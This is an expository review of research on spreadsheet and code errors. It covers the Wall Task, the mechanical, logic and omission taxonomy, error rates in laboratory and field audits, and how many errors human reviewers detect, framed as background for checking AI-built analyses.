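# Can human reviewers catch subtle errors in spreadsheets, code and analyses built by AI?

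## Spreadsheets, analytic models and the ways they go wrong

A spreadsheet is a grid of numbers and formulas that recalculates its results when a number changes. Companies use spreadsheets to set prices, and researchers use them to analyse data. Computer programs and written data analyses serve similar purposes, and the term *analytic artifact* is used here for any of the three when someone uses its output to make a decision. AI systems now build whole analytic artifacts from a person's instructions, and the usual safeguard is to have a person check the result. Researchers have measured how well people check code since at least the 1970s, and they later studied how well people check spreadsheets built by others. Most of the evidence still comes from that older work.

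### What a spreadsheet shows and what it hides

Each cell's address combines a column letter and a row number, so B4 is the cell where column B meets row 4. A cell can hold a label, a number or a formula. A formula starts with an equals sign and usually takes its numbers from other cells by address. For example, =B1*B2*B3 multiplies the values in those three cells. Other formulas can use the result, so a handful of inputs can feed a long chain of calculations that ends in the one figure somebody wants, the bottom line.

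A spreadsheet normally displays only results. A cell showing 240, the volume of a wall in cubic feet, may contain a formula that multiplies the cells for length, height and thickness. It may instead contain the formula =6*2*20, which *In Search of a Taxonomy for Classifying Qualitative Spreadsheet Errors* (Przasnyski, Leon and Seal, 2011) gives as an example of poor practice. Or somebody may have worked out 240 on a calculator and typed it in. The three cells look identical until a reader clicks on them or switches the program to display formulas, and even then the reader has to look up what each cell address refers to.

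Someone reading program code sees the instructions but not the values, the reverse of what a spreadsheet shows. A program also usually states a rule once and applies it to every row of data, while a spreadsheet usually has a separate copy of the formula in each row, and any copy can differ from the others. Aurigemma and Panko (2010) note in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* that programming errors often cause something visible, such as a crash, while a spreadsheet error usually just produces a wrong number. This difference is one of degree, since a program that does arithmetic can also run to the end and print the wrong total.

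The reader of a written data analysis sees even less of the calculation, only prose, tables and charts. Fortune's *Damn Excel* (2013) describes a well-known case. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff concluded in 2010 that growth slows dramatically once a country's debt reaches 90% of its GDP. Three economists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst later found that a spreadsheet error had left out the first five countries in the data, including Australia and Canada. A reader needs the spreadsheet as well as the paper to find an error like that.

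### The Wall Task

Raymond Panko, a business professor at the University of Hawaii, devised the Wall Task, a short bidding problem that later researchers have used repeatedly. Earlier experiments had found high error rates, and Panko wanted to know whether their problems had been too hard or had required accounting knowledge that the subjects lacked. The Wall Task needs only multiplication, addition and percentages. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) gave it to 72 business students. Of those who answered, 63% rated its difficulty 1 or 2 on a five-point scale, but more than a third of the finished spreadsheets were wrong.

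The builder has to prepare a bid for a wall, which can be lava rock or brick. Either wall would be 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick, and two people would need three eight-hour days to build it. Wages are $10 per hour per person, plus 20% for fringe benefits. Lava rock costs $3 per cubic foot and brick costs $2. The builder adds a 30% profit margin to the expected cost.

Three days of eight hours make 24 hours per person, and two people make 48 labour hours. At $10 an hour the pay is $480, and benefits of $96 bring labour to $576. The wall has a volume of 240 cubic feet, so the brick costs $480 and the lava rock $720. Panko's model solution spreads the calculation over 25 cells. A tighter version needs 18:

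| Cell | Label | What the builder enters | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Days | 3 | 3 |
| B2 | Hours per day | 8 | 8 |
| B3 | People in crew | 2 | 2 |
| B4 | Labour hours | =B1*B2*B3 | 48 |
| B5 | Pay per hour | 10 | $10 |
| B6 | Benefit rate | 20% | 20% |
| B7 | Labour cost | =B4*B5*(1+B6) | $576 |
| B8 | Length (ft) | 20 | 20 |
| B9 | Height (ft) | 6 | 6 |
| B10 | Thickness (ft) | 2 | 2 |
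| B11 | Volume (cu ft) | =B8*B9*B10 | 240 |
| B12 | Brick, per cu ft | 2 | $2 |
| B13 | Lava rock, per cu ft | 3 | $3 |
| B14 | Profit margin | 30% | 30% |
| B15 | Brick wall, cost | =B7+B11*B12 | $1,056 |
| B16 | Lava wall, cost | =B7+B11*B13 | $1,296 |
| B17 | Brick wall, bid | =B15*(1+B14) | $1,372.80 |
| B18 | Lava wall, bid | =B16*(1+B14) | $1,684.80 |

Someone who opens the file to read off the bids sees the labels and the last column.

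### Mechanical, logic and omission errors

*Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) reexamines a widely used classification that Panko and Richard Halverson drew up in the 1990s. The classification divides the errors that make a result wrong into mechanical errors, logic errors and omissions.

A mechanical error is a slip, such as a typing mistake or a reference to the wrong cell. Suppose the builder, while entering the brick cost in B15, clicks on B13 instead of B12. The brick wall is then priced as lava rock, and both bids come to $1,684.80. Someone who looks only at the results might notice this error, because two materials with different prices should not give the same bid.

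In a logic error, the builder enters the formula they intended, but the reasoning behind it is wrong. A builder who thinks the profit margin applies only to materials will enter =B7+B11*B12*(1+B14) in B17 and get a brick bid of $1,200. The same mistake gives $1,512 for lava rock, and neither figure looks odd. Some logic errors come from misunderstanding a field such as accounting, and others from faulty mathematics or reasoning. Panko designed the Wall Task so that nobody could fail it for lack of accounting knowledge.

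An omission error leaves out something that the task required. On the Wall Task this is most often the crew size, which accounted for 11 of the 30 errors in Panko's 1996 experiment. Without a row for the number of people in the crew, cell B4 multiplies three days by eight hours and shows 24. Labour then costs $288, and the bids fall to $998.40 for brick and $1,310.40 for lava rock. Nothing on the sheet looks wrong, because three times eight is 24 and every later formula is correct. But a contractor who wins the job with the brick bid will spend $1,056 building the wall.

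The omission causes wrong values in B4 and the five cells that depend on it. Panko and Halverson count this as one error, in the cell where it began. Otherwise, the error count would depend on how many cells were affected.

A *subtle error* is one that most reviewers miss but could recognise as wrong once somebody showed it to them. Panko mentions an older name, "Eureka errors", for errors that are obvious once someone points them out. Panko and Halverson also saw the opposite when they watched students work in teams. One member would warn about an error, and the others would often ignore the warning. They called these "Cassandra errors".

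In one experiment, Panko and Halverson separately classified 209 errors and disagreed about only one. Three people had added expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them, which one researcher attributed to faulty logic and the other to a slip. People can evidently apply the categories consistently, but the boundaries depend on what the builder was thinking, which the finished spreadsheet doesn't show. Panko came to think that "mechanical" had lumped together slips of the hand and lapses of memory, and a forgotten crew size is arguably a lapse too. Powell and colleagues (2008) note that one could instead sort errors by cause, effect, form, stage or risk, and in their own scheme an "omission" is a formula that points to a blank cell. Two studies that report a percentage of omissions may therefore have counted different things.

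### Wrong now, or wrong after the next change

The errors described so far all make the current bid wrong. A hard-coded value, which is a number typed where a formula or a reference to an input should be, can leave it correct. Przasnyski and colleagues illustrate this with a Wall Task sheet whose two profit formulas each contain the number 0.3. Both bids are correct, but suppose the contractor later lowers the profit rate to 25%, updates the brick formula and forgets the lava rock one. The brick bid correctly drops to $1,320, while the lava rock bid stays at $1,684.80 when it should be $1,620. Hard-coding a number that can never change, such as the 1 in (1+B14), doesn't cause this problem.

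Researchers call an error *quantitative* if it makes a value wrong now, and a flaw *qualitative* if it only makes a later error more likely. According to Panko, hard-coding is the most common qualitative flaw. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) describes a similar one, in which a user mistakes a formula cell for an input and types a number over it. If someone types 48 over the formula in B4, the labour hours are right for this wall, but they stay at 48 for the next job, when a crew of three should bring them to 72. Misleading labels can also cause errors: if a figure that already includes the profit is labelled "cost", someone may add 30% again and offer the brick wall at $1,784.64.

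There is some evidence that these flaws lead to errors. Thompson Teo and Margaret Tan found that students who typed numbers into their formulas made more errors when they later had to change the assumptions. Przasnyski and colleagues sorted the flaws in 104 Wall Task spreadsheets into twelve types. They first tried to count every instance, but different reviewers arrived at different counts, so they recorded only whether each type was present. Partly because these flaws are hard to count consistently, most research on spreadsheet errors deals with quantitative ones, and a spreadsheet that passes as error-free in such a study may still be unsafe to reuse. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili, 2026) reports an extreme example, a Wall Task spreadsheet produced by an AI tool with every figure right and no formulas.

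### Reviewing, testing and auditing

A reviewer reads the formulas and looks for errors, while a tester runs the spreadsheet and checks the output. Pryor (2008) insists on this distinction in *When, why and how to test spreadsheets*, and the missing crew size shows why it matters. To catch that error, a reviewer would have to read B4, go back to the problem and ask whether three times eight covers everything, whereas a tester who has worked out the brick bid by hand would see that the spreadsheet gives $998.40 instead of $1,372.80.

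Whether a tester finds an error depends largely on which test they run. When the profit margin is set to zero, the bid should equal the cost. On the sheet without a crew size, both are $768, so the sheet passes even though it is wrong. A tester who tries a crew of four finds the fault before doing any arithmetic, because the sheet has no cell for crew size.

Pryor regards both review and testing as necessary. Even a thorough review gives only the reviewer's opinion that the spreadsheet will behave correctly. A test is more objective, but it covers only the cases the tester runs, and the tester needs to know the right answers. Panko (2007) points out in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* that for a complex spreadsheet there is usually no source of right answers except the spreadsheet itself. The strictest form of review is *inspection*, in which people read every formula or line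 of code according to set rules.

An audit is a formal check of a sample by someone from inside or outside the firm. At the contractor's, an auditor might pick ten of the year's bids, ask who had checked them, and give an opinion on how well the firm controls its bidding. Aurigemma and Panko stress that an audit is not meant to find every error. In practice, people use all these words loosely. Many published "audits" of spreadsheets were inspections, and spreadsheet users say "testing" for anything from a glance at the totals to a reading of every cell. It therefore helps to ask what the checker did when somebody says that a model has passed an audit or a test.

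### Detection rates and false alarms

In a hypothetical review of a spreadsheet with ten errors, the reviewer reports eight cells as wrong, of which six are errors and two are correct. The *detection rate* is the share of errors the reviewer found. Here the reviewer found six of the ten and missed four, so the rate is 60%. The two reports about correct cells are *false alarms*.

A reviewer can reach a detection rate of 100% by reporting every cell on the sheet as an error, so the rate means little without the number of false alarms. False alarms waste time and can also lead to new errors. Panko describes an experiment by Dennis Galletta and colleagues in which students who used a grammar checker made more grammatical errors than students who wrote without one, because they often accepted its wrong suggestions.

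To measure how well reviewers catch errors, researchers need to know how many errors a spreadsheet contains. In ordinary work nobody knows the total, so a reviewer who finds six errors may have found all of them or six out of sixty. Researchers can put errors into a correct spreadsheet on purpose (*seeded errors*) or collect those that builders make by accident on a task with a known solution (*natural errors*). Aurigemma and Panko used student spreadsheets containing 97 natural errors, and human reviewers found 54 of them, or 56%. They had worried that people who seed errors choose ones that are simple to define and perhaps easier to find than natural errors. For human reviewers, that worry seems to have been exaggerated, since 56% is close to the rates that other experimenters had found with seeded errors.

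## How often finished spreadsheets contain errors

Researchers have used two methods to estimate how common spreadsheet errors are. Some give people a written problem with a known answer and count the mistakes in the spreadsheets they build. Others search spreadsheets that organisations already use, which is a more realistic sample, but their counts leave out any errors the searchers miss.

### Errors in laboratory spreadsheets

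The usual measure is the *cell error rate*, the share of a spreadsheet's cells in which an error originates. Cells that hold only text are usually left out. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) lists 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, each working alone, built spreadsheets with an average cell error rate of 3.9%. Programmers' error rates are similar, at 1.9% to 3.7% of lines in four large collections of code inspections in industry.

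Software companies spend 30% to 40% of their development effort on testing and inspection. According to Aurigemma and Panko, this lowers the error rate to 0.1% or 0.2% of lines by the time a program ships. Few spreadsheets get that much checking, so many probably go into use with most of their original errors.

The 3.9% average covers tasks of very different difficulty, and researchers don't all count the same cells. Rates in an earlier table by Panko range from about 1% to 21%. The 21% comes from an experiment that counted errors before the builders could correct them, and rates of 7% to 17% come from one that looked only at cells linking worksheets.

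Results on the Wall Task, the bidding problem described earlier, are at the low end. In the 1996 experiment, 27 of the 72 spreadsheets (38%) had a wrong bid, although the students made only 30 errors in total. Panko calculated an error rate of 1.7% by counting 25 cells per spreadsheet, the number in the model solution, including typed-in numbers. The students' spreadsheets generally had fewer cells, so using their actual cell counts would have given a higher rate.

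Panko and Sprague later used the task to compare undergraduates with two groups of MBA students, and Teo and Tan also used it. In *The Wall and The Ball*, Irons (2008) gave the task to 11 volunteers in Australia, most of them university staff.

| Who built the spreadsheets | Number | Share wrong | Cell error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates (Panko and Sprague) | 102 | 35% | 2.2% |
| MBA students with little or no experience (Panko and Sprague) | 26 | 35% | 2.1% |
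| MBA students with at least 250 hours' experience (Panko and Sprague) | 17 | 24% | 1.1% |
| Undergraduates (Teo and Tan) | 168 | 42% | 2.1% |
| Staff and students (Irons) | 11 | 18% | 1.7% |

Panko and Sprague's experienced MBA students did best, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and 17 people are too few to rule out a benefit from experience.

Harder problems produce more errors. Irons also set a "Ball" task that required some algebra and a law about gas pressure. Only seven people handed in a spreadsheet, and five of those were wrong. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2003) asked students to build a two-year income statement. Of the 35 who worked alone, 86% made at least one error. On average, they had estimated an 18% chance of doing so. When Panko showed one class the results and asked who thought they had got it right,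 well over half raised their hands.

### From one cell to a whole spreadsheet

A low cell error rate can still make a wrong bottom line likely. If the chance of an error in one formula is *e*, the chance that the formula is right is 1 − *e*. The chance that *n* formulas are all right is (1 − *e*)^*n*, provided the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

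If each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, a spreadsheet with 25 formulas has about a 22% chance of containing at least one error, and one with 100 formulas has a 63% chance. At Panko's average error rate of 3.9%, those chances rise to 63% and 98%. The Wall Task provides a rough check: at an error rate of 1.7% over 25 cells, the expected share of spreadsheets with an error is 35%, close to the actual 38%.

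People are bad at estimating how likely a spreadsheet is to contain an error. Even Panko wrote in 1996 that a 1% error rate per cell makes an error almost certain over ten or twenty cells, but the formula gives 10% and 18%. In a second experiment in the 2003 paper, students put the chance of an error in a given cell at 12.5% on average. At that rate, 96% of 25-cell spreadsheets would contain an error. Yet before starting the Wall Task, students put the chance of an error anywhere in the spreadsheet at 34%, or 53% if they had just read how many earlier students had failed.

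The formula overestimates the risk when errors cluster. For Irons's experiment, it predicts errors in about a third of the spreadsheets, but all the errors were in two of the eleven. It also overestimates the risk if *n* includes copies, because someone who copies a formula down a column doesn't work it out again in each row.

### Audits of spreadsheets in use

Panko also collected intensive audits of 85 spreadsheets from real organisations, and the auditors had found errors in 94% of them. Coopers and Lybrand examined 23 of the spreadsheets, KPMG 22, Mercer 30 and the British tax authority seven. A three-person team inspected part of a capital budgeting model at the telephone company NYNEX, and another auditor rebuilt two spreadsheets in a financial modelling language. These audits took several days per spreadsheet. Aurigemma and Panko cite a similar figure of 25 to 75 hours for auditing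 a spreadsheet of moderate size at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Amsterdam.

The share of spreadsheets found to contain errors depends heavily on which errors the auditors report. An older tally by Panko covered 367 spreadsheets and found errors in only 24%. Most of those 367 came with British tax returns, and the inspectors had reported only errors that meant more tax was due. But some of the high figures also come from audits that used strict definitions. Coopers and Lybrand counted only spreadsheets whose results were off by at least 5%, and KPMG counted only "major errors".

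Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, object that several of these sources are unpublished and that most give little detail about what the auditors counted or how they searched for it. They particularly criticize the use of Mercer's figures. Mercer's auditors raised "issues" about 6.9% of distinct formulas in first drafts, which the developers then revised six times on average. Nobody reported how many of the issues were errors, or how many remained in the finished models.

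Leaving out Mercer's spreadsheets hardly changes the share with errors, which falls from 94% to 91%, but it lowers the average cell error rate from 5.2% to 1.3%. Panko had calculated the 5.2% from 43 audited spreadsheets, 30 of them Mercer's, and the 1.3% is the average for the other 13.

These spreadsheets were also not a random sample. The tax authority's procedure directed its inspectors to high-risk spreadsheets, and Mercer's project-finance models averaged 2,182 distinct formulas. At a rate of one error per 500 formulas, a model of that size would have a 99% chance of containing at least one error, so we can infer little about ordinary spreadsheets from the finding that all 30 models had problems.

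In another audit, Clermont and colleagues examined three workbooks containing 78 worksheets at one industrial firm. *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (2008) reports errors in 3.03% of non-empty cells overall, but the rate in individual workbooks ranged from 0.08% to 6.7%. Only 241 of the 1,832 faulty cells contained quantitative errors.

### The Powell, Baker and Lawson audits

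Powell, Baker and Lawson, of Dartmouth College's business school, wanted a single written procedure that others could repeat. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes its eleven steps. The auditor runs two audit programs, notes what each worksheet is for and investigates the cells that the programs flag. The auditor then reads the remaining formulas and varies the inputs to see how the results respond.

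The auditors were business and engineering students or recent graduates with about ten hours' training. They applied the procedure to 50 spreadsheets from the web and from consulting companies, a bank, a college and other organisations. They could not question the people who had built the spreadsheets. An audit took 3.25 hours on average, including the time to record the errors.

The auditors found errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets, again 94%. The cell error rate was 1.8%, or 4,855 of 270,722 formulas. Unlike most laboratory counts, this one includes every copy of a wrong formula. There were 483 separate errors, each appearing in ten cells on average. A single spreadsheet accounted for more than a third of the wrong cells.

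Of the 4,855 cells, 2,111 were formulas with hard-coded values, which Panko would class as a qualitative flaw. Excluding them lowers the rate to 1.0%. The team's other papers give 0.8% or 0.9% as the lower figure, depending on how they defined an error.

Even an error rate near 1% would leave most spreadsheets of median size with an error. The median spreadsheet had 1,294 formulas, of which 105 or 193 were distinct, depending on which program counted them. If each distinct formula has a 1% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is between 65% and 86%.

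### What happened when the errors were corrected

In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007) worked with the people who had built the spreadsheets. Five organisations each found five volunteers, who each supplied one spreadsheet. Two researchers audited each spreadsheet separately, pooled their findings and discussed every suspicious cell with the developer. They ignored most hard-coded values. When they confirmed an error, they corrected it and recorded how much the most important affected cell changed.

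| What counts as a problem | Spreadsheets with at least one, out of 25 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Anything the auditors queried | 21 | 381 |
| An error confirmed after talking to the developer | 16 | 117 |
| An error that changed a number | 11 | 70 |
| An error that changed a number by 10% or more | 8 | 19 |

The paper's text gives the number of errors as 177 in one place, and *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) repeats that figure, but the counts for the individual spreadsheets add up to 117.

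Many of the 47 errors that had no effect were references to the wrong cell, which happened to contain the same value as the right one. They would affect the results as soon as the two values differed. Of the errors that did have an effect, one changed a result by $110 million, and four changed a number by more than 100%.

Two spreadsheets from one organisation contained 66 of the 117 errors, while the five from a small consulting company contained none. Powell and colleagues credit that company's highly educated staff and its culture. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* argues that nobody produces a large error-free spreadsheet by chance, and that the company must have had a serious engineering process. Both explanations are guesses based on five spreadsheets that volunteers chose, and the auditors may have missed errors in them.

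### Shorter audits or stricter counting

Aurigemma and Panko suspect that the 50 audits by Powell's team were too quick. Code inspectors can read 100 to 200 lines an hour before their detection rate drops sharply, and reviewers miss many errors even at a sensible pace. At that pace, 3.25 hours is enough to read the distinct formulas in the median spreadsheet. The largest spreadsheet had 4,081 distinct formulas and would have needed at least 20 hours, but the longest audit took 15.3 hours.

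The lack of contact with the developers may have mattered more. An auditor without the builder's instructions can hardly spot an omission such as the missing crew size on the Wall Task, and 17 of the 30 errors in the 1996 experiment were omissions. Powell and colleagues also say that their auditors sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they couldn't be sure it was wrong.

But auditors who can't ask the developer may also report errors that aren't there. In the impact study, fewer than a third of the auditors' queries turned out to be errors once the developer had explained the spreadsheet. The original 50 audits had no such check, so their error count could be too high as well as too low.

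Stricter counting explains part of the difference, since leaving out hard-coded values removes 43% of the wrong cells. The effect of longer audits is harder to judge. The inspection at NYNEX and the two rebuilt spreadsheets gave cell error rates of 1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5%, compared with about 1% for Powell's team without hard-coded values. This suggests that longer audits find more errors, perhaps twice as many, but the longer audits covered only three spreadsheets.

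A proper test would apply both methods to the same spreadsheets, as Aurigemma and Panko propose. Panko, in *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research*, adds that several inspectors should work independently, because the overlap between their findings helps show how many errors remain. The two researchers in the impact study worked independently, but their published table gives only pooled results.

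### Errors that mattered to a decision

No study has measured what share of spreadsheet errors led to a worse decision. To do so, researchers would have to follow a problem through an organisation until the outcome was known, then work out how much of the damage the spreadsheet caused. Powell and colleagues call this "an ambitious undertaking".

Of the 117 errors in the impact study, 60% changed a number and 16% changed one by at least 10%. Even a change of that size may not affect a decision. Panko points out that a small error can do real damage in an annual budget but may be negligible in the purchase of a company, where other uncertainties are much larger.

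Few of the developers in the impact study thought the errors made their spreadsheets useless. Some had known that a formula "wasn't quite right" but considered the answer close enough, though they were judging their own work. Professional auditors told Panko in 2003 that about 5% of spreadsheets had serious errors, far below the 91% in which KPMG had reported major errors.

Higher stakes did not seem to produce better spreadsheets. One of the best that Powell and colleagues saw was used to schedule nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where a mistake might have given someone two shifts in a row. The spreadsheets that a large financial firm used to calculate tax liabilities in the billions were among the more error-prone.

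## What share of errors reviewers find

On average across the published experiments, people working alone find about 60% of the errors in someone else's spreadsheet. Results from individual experiments range from below 45% to above 70%. People seem to do much worse when they check their own spreadsheets. Nearly all these figures come from small spreadsheets in which researchers planted errors, and the experiment's setup affects the result.

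### How researchers measure detection

In a typical experiment, every reviewer gets a copy of the same spreadsheet with planted errors and reports or corrects the ones they find. If 60 people each look for eight errors, there are 480 chances to find an error, and a detection rate of 63% means that reviewers found the error in about 302 of them.

The share of errors reviewers find depends on which errors the researcher seeds. Reviewers find more of them when they are conspicuous, and researchers can't seed errors they haven't thought of. The share also depends on what reviewers expect to find. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) describes an experiment in which Howe and Simkin warned 228 students that a spreadsheet might contain clerical mistakes such as misspellings. The students found 66% of them. Bishop and McDaid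 gave almost the same spreadsheet, without that warning, to another group of students, who corrected only 11% of the clerical mistakes.

Powell and colleagues object that laboratory spreadsheets are small and usually the work of one person, while organisations often use large ones that a team has built over a long period. They add that most experimenters did not train their reviewers in how to look for errors. The small size probably raises the detection rate and the lack of training probably lowers it, but nobody knows by how much.

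Panko now advises researchers to avoid seeding errors and instead use natural ones from experiments in which people built spreadsheets. Aurigemma and Panko did this in the study described earlier, and they told each reviewer only that the spreadsheet might or might not be correct. Reviewers found 56% of the errors, a fairly typical rate, so neither seeding errors nor telling reviewers that errors exist seems to distort the rate much. Still, anyone who takes part in an experiment on checking spreadsheets must suspect that there are errors to find.

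Audits of spreadsheets in use can't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows the total number of errors. At NYNEX, a three-person team found 45 errors in a module of 3,856 cells. The module contained about 56 errors if the team found 80% of them, and 90 if it found half. Panko judged in 2000 that most older field audits had probably missed more than half of the errors, but he inferred this from how the auditors had worked.

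### The main experiments

In an early experiment, Galletta, Abraham and colleagues gave six small spreadsheets to 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students (*An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, 1993). The reviewers missed 45% of the errors, even though each spreadsheet contained at most two and the researchers considered them simple and conspicuous.

In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (1996), Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues put eight errors into a one-page spreadsheet and gave it to 113 MBA students. Four groups saw it on screen or on paper, with or without the formulas, and a fifth received a printout with each formula in small type under its value. The students found about half the errors overall. Those with a printout found more than those with only a screen, but took longer.

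Students who could see the formulas did no better at finding the eight errors than students who saw only the numbers. Either most of the errors were visible in the numbers, or the students who had the formulas made little use of them. Nobody in either of Galletta's experiments found every error.

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had 60 undergraduates look for eight seeded errors and took steps to stop them from hurrying. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors and were overconfident about how well they had done. When they pooled their findings in groups of three, the rate rose to 83%.

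Howe and Simkin gave students a larger task, a workbook of a company's payroll and expenses with 43 errors. The students found 67% of the errors overall. They found 72% of data entry errors, such as negative values or numbers entered as text, but only 54% of formula errors. The overall rate would have been much lower if the workbook had contained only formula errors.

Bishop and McDaid's version had 42 errors on three worksheets. They gave it to 13 professionals, mostly accountants, and to 34 second-year accounting and finance students. The professionals had no time limit and took 28 minutes on average. The students did the task in a 60-minute class and took 36. An error counted only if the reviewer corrected it properly, a stricter test than detection. One formula referred to the wrong cell and also wrongly multiplied the value by four. Five of the 13 professionals corrected it. Another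 six noticed it was wrong but replaced it with another error, in most cases because they had spotted only one of the two faults.

Panko also describes a 2004 study by Anderson, who tested experienced spreadsheet developers on 14 errors. Fewer than 60% of the developers caught even the simplest errors. Half of the errors had detection rates below 40%, including three below 10%. If no error was caught more often than the simplest ones, the average detection rate must have been under 44%.

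| Experiment | Reviewers | Errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galletta and colleagues, 1993 | 30 accountants and 30 MBA students | Up to 12, on six sheets | 55% |
| Galletta and colleagues, 1996 | 113 MBA students | 8 | About 50% |
| Panko, 1999 | 60 undergraduates | 8 | 63% |
| Anderson, 2004 | Experienced developers | 14 | Under 44% |
| Howe and Simkin, 2006 | 228 students | 43 | 67% |
| Bishop and McDaid, 2008 | 13 professionals | 42 | 72% (corrected) |
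| Bishop and McDaid, 2008 | 34 students | 42 | 58% (corrected) |

### Why the published averages differ

Panko has published several averages. In 2000 he wrote that people working alone catch "about half" of the errors, and in *Thinking is Bad* (2008) he raised this to between 50% and 60%. Both figures are based on the same three experiments, two by Galletta and one from 1999 by Panko, which gave 55%, about 50% and 63%.

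Later averages cover more studies. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) cites eight experiments in which 982 people found 63% of the seeded errors. Panko's 2016 paper gives an average of 60% from nine experiments with more than 1,000 people. Howe and Simkin's large sample, in which participants found 67% of the errors, may have helped raise the average above the earlier figures.

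It is harder to see how one more experiment could have lowered the average from 63% to 60%. If every participant counted equally, the new experiment would have needed 49 participants who found no errors. If every experiment counted equally, a ninth experiment in which participants found about 36% of the errors would have been enough. Panko may also have changed the list of experiments in other ways.

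In the experiments in the table, reviewers found about 60% of errors on average, though results varied widely. The average is 61% if each of the 508 people counts equally and 59% if each experiment does, treating Bishop and McDaid's two groups as one experiment. These figures leave out Anderson's experiment, for which there is no exact rate.

A reviewer who finds 60% of the errors still leaves errors in many spreadsheets. As calculated earlier, if each distinct formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, the median spreadsheet audited by Powell's team had a 65% to 86% chance of containing an error. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors, without adding any, lowers that chance to between 34% and 54%.

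Panko notes that the three experiments behind his 2008 figure required people to look at every formula. Someone who only glances over the totals will probably find even fewer errors.

### Experienced reviewers

In the 1993 experiment, Galletta and colleagues tested whether expertise in accounting or in spreadsheets helped people find errors. The accountants found more of the accounting errors than the MBA students. People with spreadsheet experience worked faster but were no better than novices at finding errors in formulas. People with both kinds of expertise found the most errors and took the least time, so Panko's reading of the study, that spreadsheet experience had no effect on how many errors people found, is a little too strong.

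Bishop and McDaid, by contrast, found that professionals corrected more of the formula errors than students did (79% versus 63%). Professionals also corrected more of the violations of company rules (85% versus 65%). Bishop and McDaid suggest that Galletta's team found no such advantage because it relied on people's own ratings of their spreadsheet skill. Without the clerical mistakes, which most of the professionals considered irrelevant, the overall rates were about 77% for professionals and 63% for students.

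But the sample included only 13 professionals, and Panko considers the statistics misleading with fewer than about 30 people in each group. The professionals had also agreed individually to take part and worked without the time limit of a class, so experience may not be the only reason they did better. They did worse than the students on one formula, which compared spending with a limit of 7,000 although the instructions on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000. The students corrected it 58% of the time and the professionals 38%.

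Powell and colleagues review two other studies in which people with more experience were also better at finding errors. Purser and Chadwick asked professionals and students to identify errors in web surveys, and the experienced users found a much higher percentage. People who had the types of error explained to them beforehand found more of the qualitative flaws but fewer of the errors that made a number wrong. Teo and Lee-Partridge found that people got better at locating errors with practice, especially logic errors and omissions.

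The evidence suggests that experience helps somewhat, particularly when the reviewer knows the spreadsheet's subject, but it doesn't make a lone reviewer reliable. The professionals in Bishop and McDaid's study failed to correct about one formula error in five, and the experienced developers in Anderson's study did worse than most of the student groups. Which errors a study uses seems to matter at least as much as who reviews them.

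Reviewers may also find more errors when they check more cells. Bishop and McDaid recorded which cells each person selected and for how long. The number of cells a person selected for more than 0.3 seconds accounted for 64% of the variation in how many errors people corrected, or 61% with a threshold of one second. This suggests that some people missed errors because they never selected the cells that contained them. But the people who selected more cells may also have been more skilled or more motivated, so the result doesn't prove that telling reviewers to click on every cell would help.

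### Checking one's own spreadsheet

In many offices, the first person to check a spreadsheet is the one who built it. Panko tested this kind of self-review in the 1996 Wall Task experiment by giving most of the students their spreadsheets back to check. These students first received 20 minutes of instruction on debugging, and they were not told whether their spreadsheets contained errors.

Nineteen of these students had a spreadsheet with errors, and only three (16%) fully corrected it. Twelve changed nothing. One student started with two errors and finished with three.

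Panko had expected people to do badly at this. The thinking that leads someone to make an error may also stop them from seeing it later, and people seem to find it harder to proofread their own typing than other people's. The students' spreadsheets were also harder to read than the tidy ones experimenters prepare. Many students had put several inputs into a single cell.

The 16% isn't directly comparable with the 60% for other people's spreadsheets. It is based on how many spreadsheets ended up fully correct, whereas most of the other experiments counted errors found. This probably makes only a small difference, since just two of the 27 wrong spreadsheets in the experiment contained more than one error. A bigger problem is that more than half of the errors on the Wall Task were omissions, which people often miss both in their own work and in other people's.

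The builders had also already had one chance to catch their errors. In a study by Carl Martin Allwood that Panko cites, students solving mathematical problems detected and corrected about half of their own logic errors. A finished spreadsheet contains only the errors its builder didn't notice while working on it, so we would expect the same person to find a smaller share of them on a second look.

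A fairer comparison is with the 56% of errors that Aurigemma and Panko's reviewers found in other people's spreadsheets, because those errors also occurred naturally and the reviewers didn't know whether there were any. The gap between 16% and 56% is large, but the two experiments may have involved different mixtures of errors. To settle this, a researcher would have to give the same faulty spreadsheets to their builders and to other people.

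In Teo and Tan's experiment, students changed the assumptions in their Wall Task spreadsheets, which gave them a reason to go through their formulas again. According to Powell and colleagues, only 13 of 70 students corrected any errors while doing this, and the students also made new ones. Nobody had asked them to look for errors, so the result reflects the errors people notice in passing rather than those they can find by searching.

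### Program code and written text

Panko often compares spreadsheet review with code inspection, but his figures for code don't agree. In 1996 he wrote that people catch about half of the errors in a program. *Thinking is Bad* gives 40% to 60% for inspectors working alone, with lower rates if they rush or go on too long. His 2014 paper with Aurigemma describes the rates for code as similar to the 63% for spreadsheets, but the 2016 paper gives 20% to 40%.

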